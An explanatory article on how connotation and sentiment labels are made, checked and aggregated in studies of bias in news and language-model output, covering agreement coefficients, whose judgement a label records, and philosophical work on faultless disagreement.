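# Subjectivity of Connotation Labels in Bias Research

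## Connotation labels and how bias studies use them

Connotation is the favourable or unfavourable impression that a wording gives beyond what it literally states. For example, "The mayor turned down three interview requests" and "The mayor dodged three interview requests" both state that journalists asked three times and that the mayor gave no interview. "Dodged" also suggests that she had something to hide.

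Researchers who study bias in news, encyclopedias or language model output use connotation labels to count such differences over thousands of sentences. A connotation label marks a sentence as positive, neutral or negative in how it presents a particular person or group. With every sentence labelled, a researcher can ask whether a newspaper presents one party more favourably than another, or whether a language model writes more warmly about men than about women.

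One word is often enough to change the label. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, define connotations as cultural and emotional associations that add to a word's literal meaning. In their example, "the people opposed gun control" doesn't show the writer's opinion, but adding "selfish" before "people" does. The choice of noun can also change the label, and Hamborg and Donnay (2021), in *NewsMTSC*, give the example of "freedom fighters" and "terrorists". Verbs can have the same effect, and researchers have compiled connotation frames that record what a verb implies about its subject and object.

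What a word states is not always as easy to separate from what it suggests as it is in the mayor example. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), a study of sentences that Wikipedia editors rewrote to make them neutral, gives "pilfered from" in place of "based on" as an example of slanted wording. But "pilfered" also accuses someone of stealing. If a critic writes that a songwriter pilfered a melody, a reader who knows that she paid for it will call the sentence false, while one who knows that she didn't may call it a fair description.

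### Tone and target

Sentiment is the usual word for the positive or negative feeling a text expresses. It can mean the overall tone of a sentence or the sentence's attitude to somebody named in it, and in political writing the two often differ. Parry-Jones (2026), in *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?*, gives the example "Plaid criticised the devastating policy". The language is negative, but Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, is doing the criticising. In that study's data, 33.4% of the passages with loaded wording would have counted towards the wrong party if nobody had checked whom the wording was about.

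Iakovlev (2025), in *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, makes the same distinction for members of parliament talking about their opponents. A speech that denounces the government for the state of the economy expresses hostility toward the government, while one that only condemns the state of the economy isn't hostile to anyone in particular. Iakovlev therefore prompts a language model to identify the speaker's feeling about the political actors themselves, "not about their situations or conditions".

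A connotation label concerns the target. Some work on language models uses the related term regard, for how favourably a text leads people to see a person or group. Many studies, however, measure tone and use it as a proxy for attitude towards the target. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) had a language model give each of several thousand Albanian news articles one overall sentiment and list the people mentioned. For each outlet, they then averaged the sentiment of the articles that mention a given politician. With this method, a negative article about a flood would lower a prime minister's average even if it only mentions the prime minister visiting the victims.

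Their figures also show that a small choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. The model returned both a label and a number for each article, and the two did not match in 8.5% of cases. For ten articles on the site syri.net that mention the politician Edi Rama, every label was negative, but the average number was +0.19. The outlet therefore appears uniformly hostile to Rama by the labels and mildly friendly by the numbers.

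A negative label also doesn't mean that a sentence is harmful. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that criticism of a policy is negative but harmless, while a flattering stereotype about women is positive but harmful, so they measured toxicity separately.

### From sentences to a bias score

Researchers usually start by collecting sentences about two or more groups. They typically search for names and keep a little of the surrounding text, because a sentence on its own may be hard to judge.

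Annotators, who may be crowdworkers, trained students or the researchers themselves, then label a sample. Hamborg and Donnay showed each news sentence to five crowdworkers, who rated its attitude to a named person on a seven-point scale. The researchers later reduced the seven points to positive, neutral and negative. Annotators follow written instructions for choosing between labels but still have to use some judgment. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), annotators of old Slovene newspapers marked a mention of a group as neutral when they found no explicit or "clearly implied" evaluation, so each annotator had to decide what was clear.

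Ground truth is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or check an automatic system. The term comes from fields where labels can be checked by direct observation on the ground, but connotation labels can usually be checked only against other judgements. *NepPlural* (2026), which sorts Nepali comments on migration by the commenter's outlook, uses as ground truth the label chosen by at least two of three native speakers, with a further ruling when all three differed.

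Researchers then use a classifier, a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set. They can train one by adjusting a model until its output matches the annotators' labels on the sample. Increasingly, they instead describe the labels in a prompt to a general-purpose language model and use the human sample only as a check. Some studies mix these methods. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 86,131 news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), then trained a smaller model on those scores. Human coders labeled 250 segments, about 0.3% of that number, as a test. Liu and colleagues had three classifiers vote on sentences from Chinese language models, and the result matched the researchers' own labels on 83.5% of 200 sentences.

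Once the classifier has labelled the rest of the collection, the researchers count positive as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, and take the average for each group. The bias score is the difference:

bias score = average label for group A − average label for group B

If labels are coded as 1, 0 and −1, and 100 sentences about party A include 30 positive, 50 neutral and 20 negative, the average is 0.10. If the figures for party B are 15, 50 and 35, its average is −0.20. The bias score is the difference between the two averages, 0.30 in favour of party A. With this coding, the average equals the positive share minus the negative share, so some studies subtract the shares directly. *Framing Migration* (2025) does this for speeches in the British parliament. Its "net tone" is the number of texts that express solidarity with migrants minus the number that express the opposite, divided by the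 number of labelled texts.

The same subtraction works for other labels and scales. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) applies it to student essays written with help from language models. A classifier marks each sentence as "agentic" (about independence and achievement) or "communal" (about warmth and cooperation), and the measure of gender bias is the average agentic share in essays about men minus the average share in essays about women. In *From Minds to Models* (2026), the subtracted values are average sentiment scores for GPT models' responses under different racial conditions. The averages range from 0.27 for Middle Eastern to 0.60 for European, a bias score of 0.33 between those two.

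### The procedure in current use

Parry-Jones's study shows the whole sequence at small scale. It uses 7,237 mentions of the right-wing party Reform UK and 8,346 of Plaid Cymru in news articles from 2022 to 2026 on Nation.Cymru, a Welsh political news site. Each mention came with one sentence of context on either side. A small classifier first picked out the passages with loaded wording. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether that wording concerned the named party and, if so, scored it −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. This left 1,124 mentions of Reform UK with an average score of −0.735, and 629 of Plaid Cymru with an average of −0.211. The language model cost about six dollars to run.

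The gap of 0.52 is large, but it describes only the loaded passages. If every other mention counted as zero, the averages would be about −0.11 and −0.02, and the gap would shrink to 0.10. Both figures are legitimate, since the larger compares how harsh the loaded passages are and the smaller compares how the parties fare in an average mention. A difference between two averages also cannot show which party is treated unusually. When Parry-Jones added Labour and the Conservatives to the comparison, Reform UK fared much as they did, and Plaid Cymru was the exception.

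To check the labels, Parry-Jones reviewed 50 of the model's answers and agreed with 92% of them. This is a reasonable check that the model followed its instructions, but it relies on one reader's judgement and doesn't show whether a committed Reform UK voter and a committed Plaid Cymru voter would have accepted the same labels.

In a much larger study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label 13,777 news articles as −1, 0 or +1 towards US Democrats, and separately towards Republicans. It labelled 752 articles as favourable to Democrats and 2,136 as unfavourable, compared with 835 and 4,203 for Republicans. The average label was therefore about −0.10 for Democrats and −0.24 for Republicans, which gives a bias score of about 0.14 in the Democrats' favour.

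Xia and colleagues instead studied how an article changes when a web browser's AI feature summarises it. They labelled the summaries in the same way and compared them with the originals. On average, the browsers toned down 41.2% of the pro-Republican articles and 22.6% of the anti-Republican ones. It is unclear whether this difference comes from the browsers or from how the original articles express their leanings, though Xia and colleagues lean towards the articles as a possible explanation. Either way, the comparison depends on which original articles GPT-5.2 labelled as favourable.

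### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers usually report how often their annotators agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who label at random will still match some of the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best-known one for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of sentences and would agree on 50% by chance. Their agreement is 20 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.50, or 0.40. A kappa of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance.

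Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators each label 80% of sentences neutral and 20% negative, they will match on 68% of sentences by chance (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Observed agreement of 70% would then give a kappa of only 0.06. Many sentences in news are neutral, so an annotator who hardly reads them can still reach a high percentage agreement.

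Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the labels among the sentences. With 30% observed and 50% expected disagreement, alpha is also 0.40. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count a disagreement between positive and negative as worse than one between positive and neutral. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators, and Allaway and McKeown used it when nine researchers labelled the connotations of 350 words. The nine agreed 88.9% of the time on whether society values the thing a word names, for a kappa of 0.70.

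The checks by Xia and colleagues show how far percentage agreement and chance-corrected coefficients can diverge. Two annotators read 25 articles and their 75 summaries. They agreed on 93% of labels for attitude to Democrats and 86% for attitude to Republicans, but the alphas were almost the same, at 0.79 and 0.77. This is probably because more of the texts were neutral towards Democrats, which makes chance agreement more likely. In a separate task, on whether sentences in the summaries were factually accurate, agreement was 87% but kappa was only 0.67.

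An agreement coefficient also depends on which examples it includes. Hamborg and Donnay report a kappa of 0.74 for the sentences in their finished dataset, but 0.50 for everything the crowdworkers submitted, including work that failed quality checks and sentences on which too few workers agreed. Only about half of the sentences had enough agreement to keep.

Neither kappa nor alpha shows why people disagree. A value of 0.40 can come from tired, careless annotators, or from two groups of careful readers, one of which takes "dodged" as a smear on the mayor while the other takes it as an accurate account of what she did.

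Replacing people with language models does not remove the difficulty. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four models to rate the political bias of articles in the two encyclopedias. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, but the gap between the average ratings was almost six times as large when the judge was Claude (0.239) as when it was Grok, the model behind Grokipedia (0.041). If the researchers had used only one judge, they would have published its figure as a fact about the encyclopedias. Human annotators present the same problem. When readers disagree about the labels, it is unclear how far a bias score describes the text and how far it describes the readers the researchers happened to ask.

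## Whose judgement the label records, and when it can be correct

The sentence "The mayor dodged three interview requests" can be negative about the mayor in several senses. The reporter may think badly of her, a particular reader may think worse of her after reading it, or most readers may. A connotation label can record any of these, and annotators don't always know which one the researchers want.

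The correct label can easily differ depending on whose judgement it records. Suppose a reporter who admires the mayor used "dodged" in a sentence about her only because the word was short. A resident who has waited months for a reply from the mayor's office reads the sentence as more proof that she avoids people. In a survey of the town's adults, 55% call the sentence neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive. The correct label is then positive for the reporter's attitude, negative for the resident's reaction and neutral for most people in the town, even though nobody has misread the sentence.

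*Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes between the feelings of the speaker, the listener and other people mentioned in a text. Most research targets the speaker's feelings, often using only the words. But a newsreader who reports a war may just be passing on information, so researchers have to decide in advance whether to label her as negative or neutral. To predict how listeners feel, they also need to know something about the listeners.

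### Connotation frames

In *Connotation Frames*, Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) studied how much a single verb can imply about its subject and object. If a journalist writes that X violated Y, readers can infer that the journalist blames X and sympathises with Y. They can also infer that Y has value, was harmed, is unhappy about it and dislikes X.

A connotation frame records such inferences as answers to nine questions about a verb. Three are about the writer's attitude towards the subject, the writer's attitude towards the object, and the subject's attitude towards the object. The other six are three questions asked about both the subject and the object: whether the event is good or bad for that party, whether the verb presupposes that the party is valuable, and how the party probably feels afterwards.

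Crowdworkers answered these questions for 1,000 verbs common in the New York Times. In a pilot, people had struggled to judge a verb without context, so the researchers put each verb into five three-word sentences with a typical subject and object. Three people judged each sentence, which gave 15 sets of answers per verb. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to +1 and treated averages near zero as neutral.

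Under the strict measure, two annotators agreed if they chose the same answer out of positive, neutral and negative. An unsure annotator could choose "positive or neutral", which matched either. Strict agreement ranged from 52.3%, on whether the event was good or bad for the object, to 79.9%, on how the object felt, and was about 76% on the writer's attitude. Under the lenient measure, annotators disagreed only if one answered positive and the other negative, and agreement ranged from 91.9% to 98.0%. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.25.

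Rashkin and colleagues concluded from the lenient figures that annotators differed over the degree of a connotation but rarely over its direction. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because negative labels were rare. For the writer's attitude to the subject, 47.1% of the final labels were positive and 7.9% negative. Two people picking labels at random in those proportions would avoid choosing opposite labels about 93% of the time, and the annotators avoided it 95.5% of the time. For the writer's attitude to the object, the chance figure is about 97%, slightly above the 95.6% observed. The calculation is rough because it uses averaged labels instead of individual answers, but it suggests that chance accounts for much of the lenient agreement.

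It is also unclear whose attitude the labels record. The questions were partly about the writer, but the researchers had assembled the three-word sentences from word counts, so there was no particular writer to be right or wrong about. They also assumed that readers would usually share the writer's implied attitude. In a footnote, they accept that readers will differ and say they mean the most likely view of the "general audience". A single label therefore represents both the writer's attitude and most people's, based on crowdworkers' answers.

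When Rashkin and colleagues analysed newspapers, they found that left-leaning outlets often made John McCain and Donald Trump the subject of "attack", a verb whose frame is negative towards the attacker. They suggested that these outlets probably disliked both men, which infers journalists' feelings from how crowdworkers read a verb. The inference may often be correct, but an outlet can also report an attack simply because it happened, or write approvingly that a senator attacked corruption. The researchers left such effects of context to later work.

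### Author, reader and text in the news

*Sentiment Analysis in the News* (Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues, 2013) shows how much agreement between annotators depends on their instructions. Annotators labelled 1,592 quotations from English-language news in which the speaker and the person discussed were known. At first, they agreed on fewer than half. Agreement rose to 60% when they had to label only the speaker's attitude towards the person and ignore whether the news itself was good or bad. It reached 81% when they also had to avoid interpretation and background knowledge.

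Balahur and colleagues concluded that research on news has to separate the author, the reader and the text. An author can convey an opinion by stressing some facts and leaving out others. A reader's interpretation depends on things like culture, class and religion. The researchers chose to label the text, which in their sense contains only expressly stated opinions, and left the author's subtler methods to research on news bias.

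That choice makes sense for their purpose, but a bias researcher who adopted the same rule would lose much of the evidence. Hamborg and Donnay object that it excludes word choice, which can strongly affect how readers see a person. The rule also still requires some interpretation. In one quotation, the speaker mentions video evidence that a party's activists are giving food to voters. The quotation contains no negative word, and Balahur and colleagues count it as a failure when their software labels it neutral. But to see it as an accusation, an annotator has to know that gifts of food can be used to buy votes.

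Hamborg and Donnay asked for the author's attitude instead. They told crowdworkers to imagine being a journalist, who might write "cross the border" or "invade" depending on their view of the people involved. In earlier trials with plainer instructions, the majority label for a polarising politician was often wrong for the task, regardless of the sentence. Asking about the author helped annotators put their own attitudes aside.

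However, nobody asked the writers, so the label records a guess about them that nearly everyone in a small group shared. A sentence received a label if at least four of five crowdworkers agreed, and Hamborg and Donnay deliberately left out sentences on which randomly chosen readers would disagree. *Author's Sentiment Prediction* (2020) has annotators make the same kind of guess about whole articles, where most of the information is irrelevant to the author's view of the main person.

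### Writers and readers in emotion research

Emotion research offers better evidence on how these targets differ, because some researchers asked annotators more than one question and others asked the writers themselves.

For *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had crowdworkers rate about 10,000 English sentences in two tasks. One asked how the author felt while writing, and the other asked how people would feel, on average, when reading. Both used five-point scales for how happy, excited and in control the person felt. Which question produced more agreement depends on the measure. Individual ratings correlated more strongly with the combined ratings for the reader question (0.634 on average, against 0.605 for the writer question), but they were also further from the combined ratings (0.386 points on average, against 0.335).

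Buechel and Hahn explain the larger distances by noting that annotators attributed stronger emotions to readers than to writers, which left more room to differ. When a sentence received equally strong ratings on both questions, the distances were about the same on average. They therefore consider the reader's perspective superior. This is reasonable if the aim is consistent labels, but the instructions differed in other ways too. Only the annotators who rated writers received hints, including one that sentences in the past tense or third person tend to express neutral feelings. This may have pulled their ratings towards the middle.

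The advantage for readers also did not appear in *GoodNewsEveryone*, a study of news headlines by Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019). Its annotators reported which emotion was dominant in a headline, whether the headline would stir up an emotion in readers, and which emotions the annotators felt themselves. The kappas were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.05. Annotators who report their own feelings have no reason to agree, so the last figure is not a sign of poor work. For example, the headline "Djokovic happy to carry on cruising" mentions happiness, but Bostan and colleagues point out that a supporter of his rival Roger Federer may feel something else.

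Neither study could check its labels for writers against what the writers felt. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from people who labelled the emotions in their own posts, and had three readers try to reconstruct the labels for 1,440 of them. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Readers' labels matched one another's at 0.57 but matched the writers' at only 0.47. Taking a majority vote of the three readers raised the match with the writers only to 0.48.

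Voting removes errors that differ from reader to reader, but not misunderstandings that readers share, and these readers seem to have shared some. Their descriptions of the event behind a post were closer to each other's than to the author's. The F1 for emotions was 0.61 where a reader's description was closest to the author's and 0.34 where it was furthest away.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) also reports that speakers' accounts of their own emotions consistently agree less with observers' ratings than the observers agree with each other. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared the labels that 123 people gave their own posts with those of outside annotators. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer reached an average F1 of 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Language models scored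 higher, at 0.40, but still missed much of what the writers reported.

These results don't carry over directly to connotation. Li and colleagues used 28 emotion categories, which are harder to choose between than positive, neutral and negative. Personal posts also often depend on events that readers know nothing about. Still, the studies show that agreement among readers is poor evidence of what a writer thinks or feels, and bias studies often have no other evidence.

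### What would make a label correct

If the label records the writer's attitude, it is correct when the writer held that attitude. Researchers can ask the writer, though people may misremember or give an answer that makes them look fair. In news, a reporter may write the sentence and an editor may change the verb, so the wording may not reflect one person's attitude. For text from a language model, it is unclear whether there is any attitude for the label to match.

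A label that records one reader's reaction is correct when it reports that reaction accurately. The reader can still make a mistake, for example by clicking the wrong button or taking "she" to mean the wrong person, but another reader's different answer is not evidence of a mistake. *Persona-E²* (2026) follows this approach by asking annotators "How would you feel when reading this event?" and storing each answer with the annotator's identity code and personality scores. Such a label describes a particular person's reaction to a text, so it loses its meaning if a researcher later removes the information about that person.

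If the label records what most people would think, it is correct when more than half of a population would give that answer, whatever the annotators themselves feel. An annotator can therefore report her own reaction accurately and still give the wrong label. A small sample of annotators can also miss the majority view. If 60% of a population would call a sentence negative, five people drawn at random would still fail to produce a negative majority about 32% of the time.

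A text may have no majority label. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), five readers judged each text, and on average 1.81 chose the most common emotion.

"Most people" also has no definite meaning until the researchers name the population. Buechel and Hahn mention the sentence "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", which a journalist may write without feeling but which Italian and French readers will take very differently. Their instructions asked how people in general would feel, and the annotators lived in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most people would be happy about the result in Italy, unhappy in France and perhaps close to neutral in Canada. An average across the three countries would depend on how many people the researchers recruited in each. Work on regard has used a similar "most people" instruction.

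The same problem arises within one town. Suppose half of the adults voted for the mayor, 75% of her voters call the sentence about interview requests neutral, and 60% of the other half call it negative. The town can still have the 55% neutral majority from the earlier example. "Neutral" is then correct for the town and for her voters, but incorrect for the other half.

### Disagreement without a mistake

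Many annotation tasks specify none of these targets and just have annotators judge whether a sentence is negative about someone. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, know the same facts about the mayor and understand English equally well, but Ana thinks the sentence is negative about the mayor and Ben thinks it isn't. Philosophers disagree about whether one of them has to be wrong.

In some disputes, at least one person is clearly mistaken. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) describes two diners who agree to leave a 12% tip but disagree about how much that is. At least one of them has miscalculated or used a faulty phone. Disputes about taste seem different. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel uses the term for cases where one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. One of his examples is a dispute over whether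 Matisse is better than Picasso.

Kölbel then gives a short argument that this can never happen. In Ana and Ben's case, if the sentence is negative about the mayor, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. Anyone who thinks Ana and Ben are both faultless must either find a flaw in this argument or deny that they really disagree.

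Annotators who choose different labels do not always disagree. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, distinguish faultless disputes from "merely verbal" ones. If one annotator is describing the reporter's attitude and another his own reaction, both can be right, and better instructions would end the dispute. A sentence may also support both labels. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that two annotators may choose different emotions because a passage carries both. Similarly, "The mayor outwitted the reporters" can make the mayor look both clever and slippery, and an annotator who may choose only one label has to leave out one of these connotations.

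A more general way to deny the disagreement is to treat all such judgements as statements about the speaker. On this view, which Kölbel calls indexical relativism, "Matisse is better" means "I prefer Matisse". He objects that people can change their minds about one but not the other. Suppose Ana labels the sentence negative on Monday. On Wednesday she learns that local reporters write "dodged" whenever an official doesn't reply, and she decides that her label was wrong. It is still true that she reacted negatively on Monday, so if her label had meant only that, she would have nothing to correct.

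This is a good objection to indexical relativism as an account of what people ordinarily mean, but it doesn't prevent researchers from defining a label as a report of the annotator's reaction. If they do, they can't then describe the same labels as a property of the newspaper.

#### Truth relative to a judge

Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative. Ana and Ben disagree about the same proposition, but it can be true from her perspective and false from his. He replaces the rule against believing untruths with a rule against believing what is untrue from one's own perspective, which Ana and Ben can both follow. He compares this to tense, since on some accounts a proposition such as "It is raining" is true at one time and false at another. The linguist Peter Lasersohn developed a closely related account of words such as "fun" and "tasty", on which a sentence has the same content for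 everybody but is true or false relative to a judge.

This fits the dispute about "dodged" quite well. Ana and Ben contradict each other, neither has overlooked anything, and neither is just talking about themselves. Relative truth doesn't make every label acceptable. Kölbel allows that people can get matters of taste wrong by their own standards, for instance because they have forgotten what they are judging. An annotator who thinks that "dodged" means "forgot" is mistaken from any perspective. For a bias study, this means that "this newspaper is negative about the mayor" is incomplete without a perspective, just as "it is raining" is incomplete without a time.

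Relativism has more trouble explaining where faultless disagreement stops. Baker raises this objection about judgements of art in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, and it also applies to connotation. If somebody insisted that "terrorist" is a compliment, most people would say that he doesn't know how English speakers use the word. A relativist has to explain why that person's perspective doesn't count when Ben's does. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues that the possibility of faultless disagreement doesn't depend on a special kind of predicate. If that is right, the wording of an annotation question can't settle whether annotators can disagree without either being wrong. "Is this sentence negative about the mayor?" may have one correct answer for "The mayor is a crook" and several for "The mayor dodged three interview requests".

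*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its mind. Many studies nevertheless ask annotators to discuss their differences. Hamborg and Donnay trained five graduate students over five rounds, with group discussions and revised instructions, until their kappa reached 0.72. The students had good reason to change their labels if the discussions revealed misread sentences. But if the discussions only produced a convention for sentences like the one about the mayor, agreement rose without anyone correcting an error.

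#### Shared standards

Another reply is that Ana and Ben are arguing about a standard they share, such as how "dodged" works among English speakers or readers of the local paper. One of them can be wrong about that. Kölbel considers a version of this reply for art, in which "Matisse is better" means that Matisse ranks higher by the standard of the speaker's group. He rejects it, as before, because someone can think both that her group prefers Picasso and that it is mistaken.

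That objection is much weaker for connotation than for art, because connotation depends on usage in a way that artistic merit does not. A majority preference for Picasso doesn't make him the better painter, but if nearly all English speakers hear a criticism in "dodged", then the word is critical, and Ben can't reasonably reply that they are all mistaken.

Careful people can also get the answer wrong when they share a standard. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) argues that in some of these disputes one side believes something false although both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. In *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Davis (2015) defends a similar view for people who use the same standards and have all the relevant information. Kölbel finds such positions puzzling, because it is hard to see how a flawless method could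 lead a fully informed person to a false belief.

The puzzle doesn't arise, however, for annotators who judge what most people would think, because they are not fully informed. Ana and Ben can both make sensible guesses about the town, and a survey can then show that Ben was right. For labels of this kind, it seems best to say that both were careful and one was wrong.

A connotation label can be correct only if there is a shared standard to judge it by. If a mayor's voters read "dodged" as neutral and her opponents read it as criticism, neither English usage in the town nor a closer reading of the sentence will settle the dispute. Researchers can record one group's judgement and say which group it is, or they can publish a label for each group, as perspectivists would favour.

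## How several judgements become one label

Most bias studies publish one label for each sentence, even when several people have judged it and disagreed. Aggregation turns their judgements into that label, and the choice of method can change the result. *MAFALDA* (2023), a collection of texts with labelled fallacies, lists the usual ways of dealing with disagreement as simplifying the task, taking a majority vote and having annotators reconcile their answers. Researchers also average the answers, or discard sentences and annotators until the remaining answers mostly match.

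### The regard dataset

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) measures regard, meaning how favourably language models write about different groups. Two popular programs that score overall tone rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, so the researchers collected human labels for regard and trained a classifier on them.

The researchers combined ten openings with six groups (women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people) to make 60 prompts, such as "The woman worked as". Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and one from Google, completed them. For each prompt, the researchers chose three completions that a tone program scored as positive and three that it scored as negative. In the resulting 360 sentences, they replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that annotators' attitudes to the group would not affect the labels. This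 probably did not fully hide the group, since the sample sentences in the instructions still contain "her" and "him".

Three annotators judged what effect each sentence would have on "most people". They could answer positive, negative, no effect, mixed, opposing sides, or that the sentence made no sense. "Mixed" was for sentences with both good and bad aspects. "Opposing sides" was for sentences that one large group would find favourable and another unfavourable, such as "XYZ was aggressive in defending her policies and always got what she wanted".

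The instructions also settled some value judgements in advance. In their examples, working as a doctor is positive, working as a waitress has no effect and working as an escort is negative. An annotator who respects waitresses as much as doctors can still follow these examples, because the question is about most people's views. But some of the agreement between annotators may come from the examples.

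Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.49 over all six options and 0.67 over positive, neutral and negative alone. Sheng and colleagues treated the majority answer as ground truth. They kept only the sentences whose majority answer was positive, neutral or negative, which left 302 of the 360. They used 212 of these to train classifiers, 60 to compare versions and 30 for a final test. The best classifier matched the majority label on nearly four in five of the test sentences.

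Annotators probably use contested options such as "mixed" mostly for sentences that are hard to judge, so agreement rises when those sentences are left out. Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences as positive, neutral, negative or mixed. Neither chooses "mixed" for 80 of the sentences, and they agree on 64 of those. At least one chooses "mixed" for the other 20, and they agree on four. They therefore agree on 68% of all the sentences. If they use "mixed" equally often and divide their other answers evenly among the remaining three labels, kappa is about 0.56. Leaving out the 20 sentences raises agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.70, although neither annotator has changed an answer.

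The higher figure is accurate for the sentences that remain, but those are the easier ones. A classifier trained only on them also can't show that readers are divided, so it has to label a sentence about an aggressive politician as positive, neutral or negative.

#### Later uses of the classifier

Researchers soon applied the classifier to much larger collections of text. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took 23,679 openings from Wikipedia articles, had language models complete them, and compared the completions by tone, toxicity, regard and other measures. They measured regard only for men, women, African Americans and European Americans, because Sheng and colleagues had trained the classifier on few groups.

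Dhamala and colleagues checked their measures of tone, toxicity and gender, but not regard, against crowdworkers' labels. At least three crowdworkers labelled each text, and the researchers accepted only labels that a majority chose. They still warn that such labels are not an absolute ground truth, because annotators' culture and background influence them.

The classifier found negative regard in 30.6% of GPT-2's completions about African Americans and 30.3% of those about European Americans. A gap of 0.3 percentage points is hard to interpret when the classifier gets about a fifth of its test sentences wrong. The gap between completions about women (33.0%) and men (27.9%) was much larger.

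*Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used an extended version in which three classifiers vote, which was 80% accurate on test sentences. All three still label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Many recent studies instead prompt a general-purpose language model, as Xia and colleagues did for news articles. Their prompt did not bring back an option for opposing sides, although a prompt could easily do so.

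### Why annotators disagree

Whether aggregation helps depends on why the annotators disagreed. An annotator may have carelessly clicked the wrong button. Two annotators may have lacked context and made different assumptions about it. They may also have understood a sentence the same way but evaluated it differently, as when two readers agree that a politician was aggressive but only one admires her for it.

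*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that the labels can't all be right. The distinction between variation and error matters for majority voting, which can correct errors only if there is a correct label. For example, if there are two possible labels and each annotator independently has an 80% chance of choosing the correct one, the majority of three annotators is correct about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. But if careful annotators evaluate a sentence differently, extra votes only show more precisely which evaluation is more common among the kind of people who took part.

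#### Missing context

In *Contextual Affective Analysis*, Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019) measured the effect of context by going back to the individual answers behind Rashkin and colleagues' connotation frames. One of the short sentences in that study, "The hero deserves appellation", suggests that the writer approves of the hero, while "The boy deserves punishment" suggests disapproval of the boy.

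When Field and colleagues treated all fifteen answers about a verb as judgements of the same thing, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 for the writer's attitude to the object and 0.28 for the writer's attitude to the subject. When they compared only answers about the same sentence, alpha rose to 0.34 and 0.40. They conclude that annotators often disagree about a verb because it has different connotations in different contexts.

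This is right, but keeping the sentences apart removed only about a sixth of the disagreement, which fell from 80% to 66% of the chance level for the object and from 72% to 60% for the subject. People who read the same sentence still differed, perhaps because they evaluated it differently or because such a short sentence leaves so much out.

In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) tested how context affects the same reader's judgement of a word. University students judged 50 English words on their own as positive, negative, both or neither, and later judged each word in two different sentences. The judgement changed in 56.8% of 1,617 comparisons from 29 students. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, because judgements also changed 19.9% of the time for control words, whose sentences were meant to preserve the original impression. The researchers chose words that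 seemed sensitive to context, so the figure would be lower for English words in general.

Context also made the students more decisive. They answered "both" for 23.2% of the words on their own but only 8.9% of the words in sentences. When students had answered "both" for a word on its own, they rated it positive in a sentence 39.2% of the time and negative 34.9% of the time. Similarly, when a bias study shows annotators one sentence from a long article, some may be unsure only because they can't see the next paragraph.

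#### Repeated answers

If annotators disagree because they have different values, each should usually give the same answer when asked again. Someone who dislikes aggressive politicians will probably still dislike them in two weeks, but is unlikely to click the wrong button on the same sentence twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that checked whether annotators repeated their answers.

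In one experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. On average, they repeated 74.2% of their answers. When labelling sentiment as positive, negative or objective, they repeated 69.2%, while two different annotators agreed 63.6% of the time. Annotators therefore differed from themselves almost as often as from each other, which suggests that stable differences in evaluation explain only a modest part of the disagreement. However, the researchers had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these figures probably overstate how unstable labels usually are. Even a careful reader may change their answer on a sentence that is close to the line between neutral and negative.

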